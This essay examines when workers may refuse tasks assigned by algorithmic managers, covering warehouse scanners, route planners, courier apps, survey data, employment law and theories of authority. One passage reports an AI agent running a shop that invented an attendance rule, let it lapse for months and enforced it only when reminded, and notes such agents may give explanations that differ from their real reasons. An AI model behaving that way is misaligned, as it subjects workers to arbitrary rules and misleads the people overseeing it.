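# When Workers Should Refuse Tasks Assigned by Algorithmic Managers

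## How software assigns and enforces work

Algorithmic management is the use of software to do some or all of a manager's job of assigning, monitoring and evaluating work and disciplining workers. The practice became known through ride-hailing and food-delivery apps, where a program matches each customer with a worker who may never meet a supervisor. Warehouses, banks, hospitals and factories now use it too. An algorithmic manager is the program that gives a worker assignments. It can be a very simple rule that sends the next job to whoever has waited longest, an optimiser that compares thousands of possible routes, or a language model that writes its instructions in ordinary sentences.

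A worker who objects to an order from a program often can't tell what the order is for, or whether anyone would change it after hearing the objection. Whether refusing makes sense depends a good deal on both, so it helps to follow an assignment from beginning to end.

An assignment gives a task to a particular worker and sets the time, route, rate and pay. The software uses data about the work waiting and the people available, and ranks the possible matches by an objective. The objective is a quantity that somebody has chosen to maximize or minimize, such as parcels delivered per hour or minutes of lateness. The software selects the best match and sends an instruction to that worker's screen. Sensors record what happens next, and the software turns the record into a score. The score can lead to more work, less work, a bonus, a warning or nothing at all, and it is added to the data used for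 the next assignment.

### The picker, the driver and the courier

A warehouse picker collects the items in customers' orders. The warehouse system stores the open orders, the lorries' departure times, the shelf where each item is kept and the names of the people logged in. It is usually designed to get every order onto its lorry with the fewest hours of labour. The system selects a picker and sends the first location to a handheld scanner. The picker walks there and scans the item, and the screen then shows the next one. Each scan confirms that the item is correct and records, to the second, when the picker reached it.

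Amazon's use of such data in France is unusually well documented publicly because the country's data protection authority, the CNIL, inspected two warehouses in 2019 and fined the company €32 million in 2023. *Minimised work surveillance exists under the GDPR*, a Wolters Kluwer legal commentary on the decision, reports that the scanners feed 43 quality indicators. Supervisors can look up a worker's latest error, the time of each scan, the number of items scanned in the last hour and any interruptions.

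The dispute was largely about three indicators, described by the trade news site PPC Land. The "stow machine gun" flags a worker who scans two items less than 1.25 seconds apart while putting stock on shelves. An idle-time indicator starts once a scanner has been inactive for more than ten minutes, and a "latency" indicator covers the moments just before and after scheduled breaks. In December 2025 the Council of State, France's highest administrative court, held all three lawful. It accepted that the first exists to catch storage errors and does not pressure anyone to work faster. The court cut the fine to €15 million. The remaining fine was mainly for keeping data from every indicator for 31 days without showing why Amazon needed it that long.

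A lawful indicator can still be used to set an unreasonable target. In *Algorithmic Bosses Need Workers at the Negotiating Table*, the labour lawyers Aloisi and De Stefano (2026) point out more generally that a system can satisfy every European data protection rule and still put excessive pressure on workers.

The picker sees the next item and where to find it, but not how the system chose that task. In many warehouses, the picker also can't see the figure that a supervisor would regard as normal for the hour. The kind of work can change too. Amazon says in its statement on the case that its systems shift work between teams when orders peak, so someone who normally stores or picks products may help with packing. A supervisor is at least in the building and can listen to an explanation for a gap in the scans.

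Software plans most of a delivery driver's day before the shift starts. A typical route planner uses the addresses, parcel sizes, promised delivery times, past traffic and the estimated time for each stop. It searches for a set of routes that covers every address with the fewest vans or hours. Each driver gets one route, as an ordered list of stops on a phone or handheld device. During the day the device reports the van's position and the time of each delivery, and some fleets add sensors for speeding or hard braking. Managers can turn this data into a score, which may affect who gets the better routes or which subcontractor keeps the work.

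The driver sees the next address, the number of stops left and often whether the van is running late, but usually not the minutes allowed per stop. A driver who falls behind therefore can't tell whether the cause is slow work or a plan that didn't allow time for stairs. If the driver catches up by running between doors and eating at the wheel, the data will show a route that fits the shift, which can mislead planners into assigning one just as long the next day. The driver can normally ring a dispatcher, who may be able to send help or take parcels off the van. But where a subcontractor employs both, the dispatcher may have no control over the client's planning software.

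A food-delivery platform sends a courier an offer rather than a list of tasks. Its software uses the position of every logged-in courier, the restaurant's likely cooking time and the other orders waiting nearby to rank the couriers, typically by how quickly and cheaply each could complete the delivery. Some platforms also use customer ratings. The top-ranked courier sees the fee, the pick-up point and a rough distance, and has a matter of seconds to accept. If the courier declines or the timer runs out, the offer goes to somebody else. Once a courier accepts, the phone tracks the trip and the customer may rate it. The platform then updates the courier's figures, which often include the acceptance rate, the share of offered tasks that the courier takes.

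The screen leaves out most of what would help a courier judge the offer. It rarely shows whether other couriers have already turned the job down or how declining will affect later offers, though some platforms penalise couriers for declining. With no supervisor on the street, the courier can only ask questions through an in-app chat, where the first replies may be automatic.

EU member states had until 2 December 2026 to write the Platform Work Directive into national law, according to The Brussels Times' *EU pushes nations to redefine gig workers’ status with sweeping new directive* (2026). The directive gives platform workers a right to information about automated systems and to have significant decisions reviewed by a person with the power to change them. Human review may well restore a courier's wrongly closed account, but it can't take place within a thirty-second countdown.

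A worker who reaches a person may still not reach someone who understands the decision. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development surveyed more than 6,000 mid-level managers and summarised the results in a brief, *How widespread is algorithmic management in workplaces?* Among managers whose firms use these tools, 27% reported that people could not follow the logic of the software's decisions or recommendations, and 28% that it was unclear who was accountable when a decision turned out wrong.

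### How common it is

The same survey produced the highest figures for how widespread the practice is. Milanez, Lemmens and Ruggiu, who published the full results in 2025, asked managers in six countries whether their firms used any of 15 kinds of software tool, from shift allocation to performance leaderboards. In the United States, 90% of managers said their firm used at least one, compared with an average of 79% in France, Germany, Italy and Spain, and 40% in Japan. American firms also use more of these tools at once, with over three-quarters of US managers reporting ten or more of the 15.

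Among European firms, 69% used software to instruct workers and 67% used it to monitor them, but only 35% used it to evaluate them. Across all six countries, 23% of firms had software that rewards good performance, and 14% had software that penalizes poor performance.

These totals count a firm as an adopter whether it uses one scheduling program in one department or runs everything this way. The OECD attributes the high rates to its broad definition, which includes software that only collects data about workers. Many of the tools don't use AI.

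Surveys of workers give much lower numbers. Eurofound's *Algorithmic management in European workplaces* (2026), which draws on the EU agency's 2024 survey of working conditions, reports that 19% of employees say a computer program monitors their performance, 18% say one allocates their tasks and 10% say one determines their working hours. The European Commission's Joint Research Centre ran a separate telephone survey of 70,316 respondents across all 27 member states in late 2024 and early 2025. Based on that survey, *Digital Monitoring, Algorithmic Management and the Platformisation of Work in Europe* (Gonzalez-Vazquez, Fernandez-Macias, Wright and colleagues, 2025) reports that 24% of workers have their working time allocated automatically. The centre's shorter brief on the same data, *Digital monitoring, algorithmic management and the platformisation of work in the EU* (2025), puts the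 figure for tasks at 21%.

The two surveys give similar figures for tasks but very different ones for hours. Part of the gap may come from wording, since a program that "determines" working hours sounds stronger than one that allocates shifts. Eurofound also restricted its analysis to employees. Roughly one EU worker in five gets tasks from software, which is probably the most useful single figure for thinking about refusal.

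Countries and sectors differ a lot from the average. In Poland the share is 40%, and the Joint Research Centre found that automated direction of work is most common in transport. About 7% of EU workers are in a position similar to the picker's or the driver's, with their physical location tracked digitally and their work directed automatically. Only 2% work under every main type of monitoring and algorithmic management. Remote freelancers who find work through online platforms are watched much more closely. In a survey by Eurofound and the European Labour Authority, three-quarters reported constant time tracking and half reported screen surveillance.

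Most forecasts are for workers' exposure to algorithmic management to rise. The European Parliamentary Research Service's *Digitalisation, artificial intelligence and algorithmic management in the workplace* (2025), which evidently uses a wider measure, projects an increase from 42.3% to 55.5% in the medium term.

### Managers built on language models

The scanner system, the route planner and the courier app all select from options that their designers defined, such as which courier to send or whether stop 14 comes before stop 15. The designers also fixed the form of the instructions in advance. A language-model agent works differently. A language model is a program trained on very large amounts of text to produce more text, and an agent is such a model running in a loop with tools such as an email account, a calendar or a payment card. Its operators state a goal in ordinary words, and the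 model works out the steps, writes the instructions itself and can make rules that nobody asked for.

A worker managed by a language-model agent can also ask it to explain a decision, which a picker can't do with a scanner. The agent will reply fluently, but the reasons it gives may not be the ones that produced the decision.

The best-documented case so far is a shop in San Francisco. Stan (2026), in *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker*, describes how Andon Labs, an AI safety startup, leased the premises for three years and left an agent called Luna to set up a profitable business there, with a $100,000 budget, a company payment card and internet access. Luna, which runs on Anthropic's model Claude Sonnet 4.6, chose the stock, set the prices and opening hours and hired the staff. It runs the shop through security cameras, email and a phone line. Fortune (2026) reported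 that at a café set up by the same startup, the lead agent advertised for a barista, screened the CVs, interviewed candidates by phone and made the offers without human help.

Luna's record as a supervisor is mixed. Within two weeks of the opening, KTVU's *New store managed by AI agents opens in San Francisco* mentioned problems with employees' schedules and large unnecessary orders. Luna also wrote an attendance policy and lost track of it. One worker arrived late for 17 of 23 shifts, and for months the agent issued warnings and arranged extra training but took no contractual action. Eventually people at Andon Labs told it to search its memory for its own rules and assess whether the worker was still a good fit. Luna recommended dismissal, and the humans reviewed that recommendation and carried it out.

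Lukas Petersson, a co-founder of the lab, said a human boss would probably have fired the worker much sooner, and he rejected the idea that the AI was more ruthless. One worker in one shop is too little evidence to decide that. The episode is better evidence of a failure that route planners don't have, in which the manager makes up a rule and then stops applying it until someone reminds it. Workers may find that such a rule goes unenforced for months and is then fully enforced again.

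Andon Labs also limited the harm that a bad decision by the AI agent, Luna, could do. The lab itself formally employs everyone in the shop, with guaranteed pay, and its stated policy is that nobody's livelihood depends on an AI's judgement alone. An ordinary employer, with no experiment to protect, might monitor an AI manager less closely.

RentAHuman, a website that opened in February 2026, has no such employer in the middle. AI agents can hire people there for physical tasks through a software interface, and an escrow system handles payment. *Security Risks of AI Agents Hiring Humans* (2026) cites the site's own count of 539,000 registered workers within two weeks, and the site's figure had passed 776,000 by the time JURIST published *A Website Puts Human Labor Up for Rent* (2026). Signing up is easy, though, so these counts are weak evidence of how much work is available. An Ars Technica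 reporter earned nothing on the site, according to *I spent two days gigging at RentAHuman* (2026). The agents usually act for a company or a developer, as JURIST points out, so most instructions are given on behalf of some person or firm, whether or not the worker learns who.

### Legal status and misaligned directives

An employee works under an employer's direction for wages and has most of the law's protections at work, such as minimum pay and limits on dismissal. An independent contractor sells a service as a separate business, is in principle free to turn work down, and lacks most of those protections. The assistants in Luna's shop are plainly employees of Andon Labs. Couriers' status is disputed because many platforms class them as contractors while directing their work closely. The Platform Work Directive includes measures to help decide which status is correct.

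Workers of any status can receive a misaligned directive, which is an instruction that serves an aim that the system's operators, the law or the public did not authorise. The term comes from concerns about very capable AI, but an ordinary route planner can produce such a directive.

Route-planning software can leave out a driver's break even if nobody at the company decided that drivers should go without rest. Suppose the software scores routes by parcels delivered per shift, with one parcel at each stop, and each stop takes four minutes, including driving. An eight-hour shift then holds 120 stops without a break, or 112 with a half-hour break. Unless someone has programmed the break as a requirement, the software will issue the 120-stop route because it scores higher, even though the law may well forbid working without a break.

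If a manager had knowingly approved the 120 stops, the operators would have authorised the aim, and the remaining question would be whether the law and the public had authorised it too. A route that sends the van to a closed bridge is a different kind of fault, because everybody agreed on the aim but the program carries it out badly using an out-of-date map. The driver's phone shows a list of stops in both cases, which is a problem for anyone who hopes that workers will catch misaligned directives by refusing them.

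## What counts as refusing an assigned task

A driver who is assigned a 120-stop route with no break could call the dispatcher and refuse it. The driver could also take a break anyway and bring eight parcels back, or turn in the van keys and quit. The delivery figures would show undelivered parcels in all three cases, but only a driver who calls tells anyone that the route is at fault.

Refusal means knowingly not doing an assignment that one could do, because one objects to it. A courier whose phone has died hasn't refused the offer she never saw, and a picker who can't lift a box hasn't refused to lift it. The objection has to concern the assignment itself, such as its purpose, danger, pace or pay. Someone who turns down a delivery because it's nearly dinner time is acting on a preference, not an objection. The two are harder to distinguish when the reason is money. A courier who turns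 down three pounds for six miles may find the pay insulting or may prefer to wait for a better offer, and plenty of couriers probably think both at once.

Under this definition, a refusal can be silent, and many are. Refusing spares the worker from doing the task. How much more it achieves depends on whether the worker states the objection, whether the task stops or passes to someone else, and whether anyone with the power to change things learns the reason. The table compares refusal on these three points with the acts people most often confuse with it.

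| Act | Does the worker state an objection? | What happens to the task? | Does anyone with power learn the reason? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open refusal: saying no, and why | Yes | It stops or passes to someone else | Only if the right person hears it |
| Decline: turning down an offer through an option the system provides | No | It passes to the next worker | Rarely |
| Deviation: doing the task in another way | Seldom | It gets done | Only if someone asks |
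| Gaming: exploiting a flaw in how the software measures or allocates work | No, since the trick depends on secrecy | It gets done or passes on | No, though managers may find the trick |
| Contesting: disputing a score, payment or penalty afterwards | Yes | It is already over | Sometimes |
| Quitting: leaving the job | Sometimes | It passes to a replacement | Sometimes |
| Strike: stopping work together to win a demand | Usually | Some stops and some passes on | Usually |

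Refusing a task can overlap with quitting or with declining an offer. A warehouse picker who quits rather than climb a damaged rack has also refused the task. A courier who presses "decline" because the customer threatened her last week has refused, although the platform will record an ordinary decline.

A strike differs from refusing an assignment mainly in its target. According to Labor Notes' *Mexico's Gig Workers Fight Efforts to Hollow Out Their Employee Status Win* (2026), hundreds of Mexican drivers and couriers stopped work for two hours on 15 May 2026 to demand fair rates, an end to unjustified deactivations (the closing or suspension of workers' accounts) and a collective agreement. They didn't have to object to any particular delivery. A strike also may not stop the work. Komposch's *Just-Eat-Rider streiken jetzt auch in St. Gallen!* (2026), an article in a Swiss union newspaper,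 reports that Just Eat responded to its riders' strikes with threats and hired strikebreakers who didn't know they were breaking a strike.

### Four hard cases

When a courier lets an offer time out, the platform has little evidence of why. She may have been locking her bike, holding out for a better fee, or declining because she recognised an address where someone attacked a colleague. Only the last is clearly a refusal, but all three look the same in the data. In each case, her acceptance rate may fall and the offer goes to another courier.

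Some drivers refuse trips without leaving a record of the refusal. Cameron and Rahman, in *Expanding the Locus of Resistance*, compared a ride-hailing platform with a freelancing platform, using interviews and their own experience as workers and customers on each. They studied covert resistance, meaning actions that undermine an organisation's control and are hard for it to observe. Drivers who didn't want a trip would phone the passenger, invent a problem and ask the passenger to cancel. The platform then recorded the cancellation as the passenger's decision. The passenger might pay a small fee, while the driver kept a clean record and, at an airport, a place at the front of the queue.

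A picker who scans slowly on purpose is still doing the assigned task. If the assignment includes a work rate (the number of items per hour that the system requires), her slowness is a deviation from one of its terms. It becomes an open refusal of the rate if she tells her supervisor that she won't go faster because her shoulder hurts. If she says nothing, her figures look the same as those of someone who is new, tired or bored, and her supervisor learns the reason only by asking.

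Drivers who log off together may be gaming the software or striking. Many delivery platforms raise the fee when few couriers are available, so a group can log off in one area, wait for the software to register a shortage and log back on when the fee has gone up. This is gaming, and it works only while the company doesn't know about it. A group that announces its demands before logging off is on strike. The number of available drivers drops in the same way in both cases, so the announcement distinguishes a strike from gaming.

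A worker who complains about a task but does it anyway hasn't refused it. The complaint may still do more good than a silent refusal if it reaches someone who can change the next assignment. But it doesn't change the current one, which is a serious drawback when the task is dangerous or wrong in itself. The same is true of contesting a decision afterwards. The workers Cameron and Rahman studied called filing a dispute a "Hail Mary", an attempt with little hope of success, although one driver got his money back by offering the platform his dashcam footage.

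### Tricks in Amazon's warehouses

Much of what warehouse workers do about assignments they dislike falls between obeying and refusing. *Fulfillment of the Work Games* (Cheon and Erickson, 2025) describes this behavior in unusual detail. Cheon spent two years following three online communities run by Amazon warehouse workers, two on Reddit and one on Discord, and interviewed 16 workers from 16 warehouses in 12 American states. The researchers had no access to the warehouses, and many of the people Cheon approached declined to talk, some because they suspected she worked for Amazon. The study is therefore good evidence that certain practices exist, but a weak basis for estimating how common they are.

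Workers in these communities said the standard rate for a newly hired picker was over 200 items an hour, and 420 in peak season. One interviewee explained how pickers get out of a route whose items are too far apart for them to meet the rate. They log out of the scanner and wait five minutes. By then the software has detected that nobody is working on those orders and has assigned them to another worker. When the pickers log back in, they will probably get a better route.

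This trick fits the definition of refusal almost exactly. The picker knows what the assignment is, could do it, thinks it unfair and doesn't do it. But the bad route goes to a colleague, whose rate will suffer, and no manager has been told that the software is producing routes that people can't complete at the required speed.

Other tricks change what the tracking system records. One worker used a printer on her cart to print the shelf and item barcodes, then scanned them where she stood instead of walking to each location. Another, with ten identical books to put away, scanned one book and the shelf ten times, then shelved them all. Workers at neighbouring stations scanned an item for each other during toilet breaks so the system wouldn't count the breaks as time off task.

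Cheon and Erickson interpret these as "work games", an idea from the sociologist Michael Burawoy. Burawoy worked in a factory where the machine operators, himself included, became absorbed in beating their quotas. He argued that nobody can play such a game while questioning its rules, so the players end up consenting to the quota even as they find clever ways around the job. Cheon and Erickson divide the warehouse tricks according to how much consent they involve:

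- In active consenting resistance, workers accept the target and outwit the tracking. Scanning printed barcodes is an example.
- In passive consenting resistance, they quietly break a rule while keeping up the rate, for instance by sitting on a case of water at a workstation where sitting isn't allowed.
- In non-consenting resistance, they won't play at all. The examples are clocking in from elsewhere with a fake GPS location and hiding in the toilets.

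Both examples of "non-consenting" depend on nobody noticing, although the term suggests open refusal. A worker who hides in the toilets has rejected the whole arrangement without telling anyone which part is wrong. The three categories don't really cover a worker who tells a manager, "420 an hour is too fast and I won't do it."

The consenting tricks also raise the recorded rate, so a manager who looks only at the figures has reason to think the target is realistic, as happens with the driver who eats at the wheel. Cheon and Erickson thought Amazon was unlikely to eliminate the tricks, because most of them serve its interest in high productivity. They found little collective action, and suggest this may be because the system measures everyone individually and because the company closely monitors attempts to organise.

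### How platform managers interpret resistance

Most research on resistance relies on workers' accounts. For *Algorithmic management and worker agency*, Dasgupta, Carbery and colleagues (2026) instead interviewed managers and technical staff to find out whether workers inadvertently strengthen the systems they resist. They held 37 interviews with 17 people who had between them worked for ten food and grocery delivery platforms. The interviews are valuable because platforms seldom give outside researchers access, but the participants were the small minority willing to talk. Of 73 people who accepted the lead author's invitation to connect on LinkedIn, nine agreed to an interview, and the team found the rest through personal contacts and referrals.

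The managers typically noticed resistance as an odd pattern in the data, sometimes a week or two late. They then had to guess at its cause by checking for a software fault, asking the restaurant or comparing location signals. They sorted what they found into gaming, fraud and industrial action. An unannounced log-off was especially easy to misread. One manager said the company might assume that "probably the competitor is paying a lot of money" and that everyone had gone there.

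Once a company identified a trick, it usually changed the software for everyone. When couriers pushed up fees, one platform capped each offer at £45. Couriers who faked their GPS location prompted closer location checks, even for couriers who had never faked anything. Dasgupta and colleagues conclude that workers who exploit gaps in the software often end up testing it for free, because the company finds each gap through them and closes it.

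That is convincing for tricks that cost a platform money, but the study's idea of resistance is very broad and includes marking a meal as delivered without ever handing it over. Requiring customers to give couriers a two-digit code at the door cut those cases to about a tenth, and it's hard to see this as a defeat for workers generally. The study also has no figures on pay or conditions before and after the changes, so it can't show how much worse off the other couriers became.

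Declared strikes cost the platforms little. One manager put the loss from a strike just before Valentine's Day at about 13,000 and called it "peanuts". Some platforms limit failed orders with software that hides restaurants from customers when too few couriers are working. But company staff still had to get involved. A public affairs manager said that no automated system could fix a strike and that the company had to understand what was happening. Another manager described a special team that meets protesting couriers to look for common ground. Dasgupta and colleagues suggest that open collective action may therefore win more dialogue and concessions than individual tricks. This suggestion rests on the word of a few managers, who have some reason to present their companies as good listeners.

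### Whether hidden resistance can replace open refusal

There's a decent case that hidden resistance can count as refusing a task. It works at once, and the worker doesn't have to persuade anybody. Cameron and Rahman point out that the platform has to match the passenger again when a driver avoids a trip, and that it loses its commission when a freelancer abandons a project to escape a bad rating. They argue that hidden resistance can weaken a platform's control as well as reinforce it. If enough couriers avoid the same job, the company has a financial reason to find out why.

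When workers avoid a task, the software may find someone else to accept it before anyone investigates why. Suppose a block of flats has a broken, unlit staircase. Nine couriers who know the building let the offer time out, and the fee climbs from £5 to £9. The tenth courier, who is new to the area or short of money, accepts, and nobody at the platform has learned about the stairs. If one of the nine had called a person who can suspend deliveries to that address, the call would have protected the tenth courier as well.

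Even when every courier silently refuses an order, the refusal can be attributed to the wrong cause. On the platform with the £45 cap, if couriers keep rejecting an order for more than 15 minutes, the customer gets a message that no riders are available. The delivery stops, but the platform records it as a staffing shortage. If the real cause was an unsafe building or an illegal item, the next order from the same customer will go out to couriers as usual.

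Cameron and Rahman found that workers have the most room for covert resistance before a task begins and the least after it ends, because customers gain power over them along the way. But a courier often doesn't discover a problem with a task, such as a staircase, until she arrives. By then she has accepted the job and the customer is waiting, so most of the easy ways to avoid it are gone.

Speaking up may not help either, because the person who hears the objection may be unable to act on it, like the subcontractor's dispatcher, or may choose not to. One manager told Dasgupta and colleagues that around 2015 the company knew of widespread fraud and "nobody cared about it because we were growing business". A growing company could presumably ignore an objection to a dangerous address for the same reason.

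A worker who expects to lose her account for saying no has good reason to let the timer run out instead. She can still report the staircase through a union or an anonymous safety line, if there is one, so that she doesn't just leave the job for the next courier.

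## Why workers owe obedience, and where wrongful tasks end it

Few assignments raise an objection as serious as a broken, unlit staircase. The next shelf or the next address is a fair thing to ask of a picker or a driver, and an employee who refused it on a whim would be breaking an agreement. The usual argument for obeying a program's instructions has three premises:

1. The worker has agreed to take direction from the employer.
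2. The employer may give that direction through software.
3. This particular instruction is lawful and reasonable.

If all three conditions are met, the worker ought to do the task even if she would have planned it differently. Most warehouse staff meet all three on an ordinary day, but many couriers don't meet the first.

### Lawful and reasonable orders

In common-law countries, courts treat a duty to obey as part of every employment contract, even if it is unwritten. South Australia's Law Handbook describes the duty as getting on with the work and fitting in, within reason, with how the employer runs things. The Australian law firm Holding Redlich traces the test for a binding order to *Darling Island*, a 1938 case about a stevedoring company. The order must concern the job, involve "no illegality" (quoted in Murphy 2014, on the Australian Parliament's website), and be reasonable.

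That lets employers give a wide range of orders. Murphy describes a worker who was returning from an injury and wouldn't see a doctor chosen by the employer. The worker argued that the order was unlawful because neither the legislation nor the workplace agreement specifically required the visit. The Fair Work Commission, Australia's workplace tribunal, rejected the argument and upheld the dismissal. By the same logic, a warehouse picker can't refuse to go to the next shelf her scanner assigns just because her contract doesn't mention scanners.

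A worker who refuses may also have to prove she was right. In Hong Kong, according to CLIC's *Duty to obey lawful and reasonable orders*, disobedience can amount to a fundamental breach of contract, and the employee must show a reasonable excuse. An excuse is harder to prove when software gives the order, because the evidence is often a figure the worker can't see, such as the minutes a route planner allows for each stop.

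### What the worker agreed to

Owens (2026), in *Authority and Agreement*, argues that an employee promises to act as the employer's agent, which lets the employer create new duties for the employee simply by announcing them. A builder who agrees to fit a kitchen makes no such promise, so the customer can't then order her to mend the roof. The employer also takes over responsibility for what the employee does in obeying. In Owens's example, an employee is ordered to dismiss a colleague who may not deserve it. The employer is responsible for the dismissal, though the employee is still responsible for how tactfully she breaks the news.

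Owens thinks that workers can be obliged to follow even foolish orders, because a firm could hardly function if people followed only the orders they agreed with. A picker who thinks her scanner's route is longer than necessary should generally follow it anyway.

Unlike an employee, a genuinely independent contractor has no duty to accept the next task. A self-employed courier has agreed only to deliver the orders she accepts. The platform may rank her lower for declining, but that is a threat rather than a command. Owens points out that a protection racketeer makes it wise to pay without convincing anyone that they have a duty to. Similarly, a penalty for declining gives the courier a reason to accept, but doesn't make it wrong to decline. A platform that expects couriers to feel obliged to accept is asking for an employee's obedience without taking on an employer's responsibilities.

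Employees' agreement may also be weaker than it looks. The philosopher Elizabeth Anderson compares the modern firm to a dictatorship. *When the Market Was “Left”* and the lecture that follows it describe a government in which almost everyone has a superior who can change orders without notice and whom subordinates cannot vote out. She calls this private government, meaning "arbitrary, unaccountable power over those it governs". The Economic Policy Institute's *Understanding the claims about labor markets in debates on ‘Private Government’* summarises her view that only a small minority of workers can realistically leave.

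If a worker can't afford to leave, her staying is poor evidence that she consents. David Hume made this objection to the idea that people consent to their government by living under it. He compared them to a man carried onto a ship who obeys the captain because his only alternative is the sea. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Authority* (2004) replies that people often commit themselves to avoid something terrible, as when they buy health insurance or agree to a ceasefire, and that we still hold them to it. Owens adds that most people in a modern economy can choose which employer to work for, even if they have to work for somebody.

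The reply is convincing for ordinary tasks. Someone who took a warehouse job because the rent was due still agreed to pick orders. It's much less convincing for terms that appear later, such as a work rate that goes up every peak season, because she couldn't consider them when she signed and may not be able to leave now. In Anderson's history, the master of a small workshop before the Industrial Revolution worked beside his journeymen, so he couldn't impose a pace or conditions that he wouldn't put up with himself. The people who choose a route planner's objective, by contrast, may never have delivered parcels themselves.

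Anderson's idea of private government describes a warehouse better than a delivery platform. In *Book Review*, an LSE blog post on Anderson's lectures, Singer (2017) wonders whether the gig economy needs new concepts and points out that Uber's drivers respond to prices rather than follow commands.

Muldoon and Raekstad (2022), in *Algorithmic domination in the gig economy*, think that penalizing a choice can be a form of domination too. They define domination as being subject to power that one can't control. Domination is algorithmic when software directly determines how that power operates, with no need for a person to interpret its instructions. Suppose a courier can accept an order, decline it or log off. If the platform penalizes declining, she still has three options, but one is now worse and she had no say in the change.

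This definition covers both the picker and the courier, but it's very broad. It also covers a shop that offers its supplier less for apples, since that worsens one of the supplier's options. Domination also doesn't settle whether a worker must follow a particular instruction. A courier with no influence over the platform should still hand over the dinner she has agreed to deliver.

Muldoon and Raekstad don't think the technology itself is to blame. CoopCycle, a European federation of courier co-operatives, has its own dispatch software, and a co-operative's members can decide together what delivery times are acceptable and what the app should optimise for. Christiaens (2024) also favours worker-owned platforms, but warns that they face serious challenges in becoming a realistic alternative. Even in a co-operative, a rider would normally have to follow the dispatcher's list on the day. Owens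 makes this point about any employee-owned firm, arguing that between annual meetings the employees have to accept the managers' direction, and that someone who ignores it wrongs her fellow owners.

### Orders that no person wrote

Employers have long been able to direct people without speaking to them. A factory bell starts the shift, and workers treat it as the employer's instruction. A scanner can work the same way. The employer has told the staff to follow it, so a picker who ignores the scanner is disobeying the employer. Because the software's authority comes from the employer, it can't have more authority than the employer does. If a manager couldn't lawfully order a driver to skip her break, a route planner can't either.

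The comparison with a bell isn't perfect, because somebody decided when the bell should ring. Owens defines a command as communicating an intention to put someone under an obligation. Perhaps nobody at the company intended the 120-stop route or even saw it. Some rules also seem to assume that a person gives the orders. Holding Redlich quotes the code for Australian public servants, which requires them to follow directions from "someone in the employee's Agency who has authority". A tribunal might well decide that this describes the official who introduced the software, but that official would then have to take responsibility for its instructions.

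Owens's central conjecture is that nobody can impose an obligation just by declaring it unless they also take responsibility for what the other person does to fulfil it. If Owens is right, an employer who won't take responsibility for an instruction can't expect workers to obey it. A manager who tells workers to follow the app, then blames the app for what they did, is trying to have the power without the responsibility. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes the philosopher Nathan Adams's similar view that an authority must be sufficiently trustworthy and must recognise the responsibility that comes with directing people. The OECD's survey of managers suggests that unclear accountability is fairly common.

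Defenders of algorithmic management can reply that the employer remains answerable whatever the software does. Muldoon and Raekstad, otherwise severe critics, largely agree. They hold that it is owners and managers who dominate workers, because they chose to introduce the system and they keep it running. They would say the same even if the software one day needed no human intervention. In 2024 a tribunal in British Columbia rejected Air Canada's argument, in effect, that the chatbot on its website was responsible for its own wrong advice to a customer, and ordered the airline to pay.

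But a worker often needs an answer before doing the task, and holding the employer to account comes afterwards. Muldoon and Raekstad report that managers who seldom deal with workers directly are less likely to make concessions.

An order given without reasons can probably still bind. Many human managers set an eight o'clock start without explaining why, and their staff still have to turn up on time. *The root of algocratic illegitimacy* (2025), which is about government by algorithm, argues that opacity undermines legitimacy only when it leads to violations of the public's rights or of duties owed to the public. By contrast, *Freedom under algorithms* (2025) argues that management by software erodes free choice because it is unpredictable and asocial.

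The harm opacity does to workers depends on what it hides. A picker loses little if nobody explains why the next item is at the far end of the building. A driver who can't find out whether her route assumes an illegal speed loses much more, because she can't tell whether the employer had any right to assign it.

### When software knows better

Agreement isn't the only possible basis for authority. In *The Problem of Authority*, Joseph Raz asks how anyone could justify subjecting their will to someone else's. His answer, known as the service conception, is that an authority is normally justified if following its directives helps people act on the reasons they already have better than deciding for themselves would. The directive then replaces some of their own reasons, so they don't have to weigh everything again each time.

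A driver with 112 stops has reason to get the parcels to the right people, to drive safely and to be home on time. The route planner has data on traffic and where the other vans are going. If its order of stops takes eight hours and hers would take nine, she'll do better to follow the list than to reconsider it at every junction. In Raz's terms, the planner has authority over the order of the stops.

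The software that produced the 120-stop route doesn't have authority over whether the worker rests. Raz thinks directives should be based on reasons that already apply to the person receiving them, and the software took no account of rest. In a similar example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a workplace manager's directive can override an employee's belief that another method would be more efficient, but the objection that a task is dangerous or immoral may lie outside the manager's authority.

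The philosopher Stephen Darwall argues that being right doesn't entitle anyone to obedience. A financial adviser's clients may get richer by doing as she says, but she can't demand that they do. *Legitimate Power, Illegitimate Automation* (2024) finds that theorists writing about automated decisions often make a related mistake, treating accuracy or efficiency as if it made a decision legitimate. An employer has a right to demand compliance because the employee promised it. For a contractor who made no such promise, a route planner's instructions are closer to advice, however good they are.

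A worker also has to be able to tell whether the software deserves to be followed. Placani, in *Joseph Raz’s Service Conception and the Limits of Knowability*, examines the condition that people be able to form reliable beliefs about whether an authority is legitimate. A driver can compare the planner's routes with her own over a few weeks, but a new courier with thirty seconds to accept an offer can't do anything similar. Raz advises people to look out for clear exceptions and otherwise follow the rule, so that they don't have to check every instruction. An order to commit a crime is one of the clearest exceptions.

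### Orders to break the law

Owens says that a driver has no obligation to obey if her boss tells her to drive at twice the speed limit to make a delivery on time, and that she is responsible for the act if she does obey. The common-law test gives the same result, since an unlawful order isn't binding. But a worker who was right to refuse can still lose her job.

The risk is greatest in the United States, where most employment is "at will", meaning the employer can dismiss someone for any reason the law doesn't forbid, or for none. Courts in most states have therefore created a public-policy exception, which lets workers sue if an employer fires them for refusing to do something illegal. Some states define the exception broadly, and a few rely on statutes instead.

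Texas has a narrow version of this exception, which its Supreme Court created in *Sabine Pilot Service v. Hauck* in 1985. Michael Hauck was a deckhand whose employer told him to pump the boat's bilges into the water. He had seen a notice on board that this was illegal, and the Coast Guard confirmed it when he called. He refused and the company fired him, though it said it did so because he had neglected other duties. The court let him sue, but it limited the exception to workers fired solely for refusing to commit a crime.

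A sole-reason test is especially hard on people whose work a program scores. Almost everyone's data includes a bad week, which an employer can cite as another reason for firing them.

In Britain, an employee with enough service can claim unfair dismissal. In *Morrish v Henlys* (1973), a driver was dismissed for refusing to accept false entries in the company's diesel records. The employer said that adjusting the records was common practice, but the court held the dismissal unfair because the driver had no duty to go along with falsifying them.

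In these cases somebody asked for the illegal act, but software seldom does so openly. No route planner tells a driver to speed, though it can assign stops that she could finish on time only by speeding. If she finishes late, the record makes her look slow. She'd do better to raise the problem with a manager, preferably in writing: "This route needs ten and a half hours of driving. Do you want me to do it?" The manager then has to change the route or give an order that a court would recognise as illegal.

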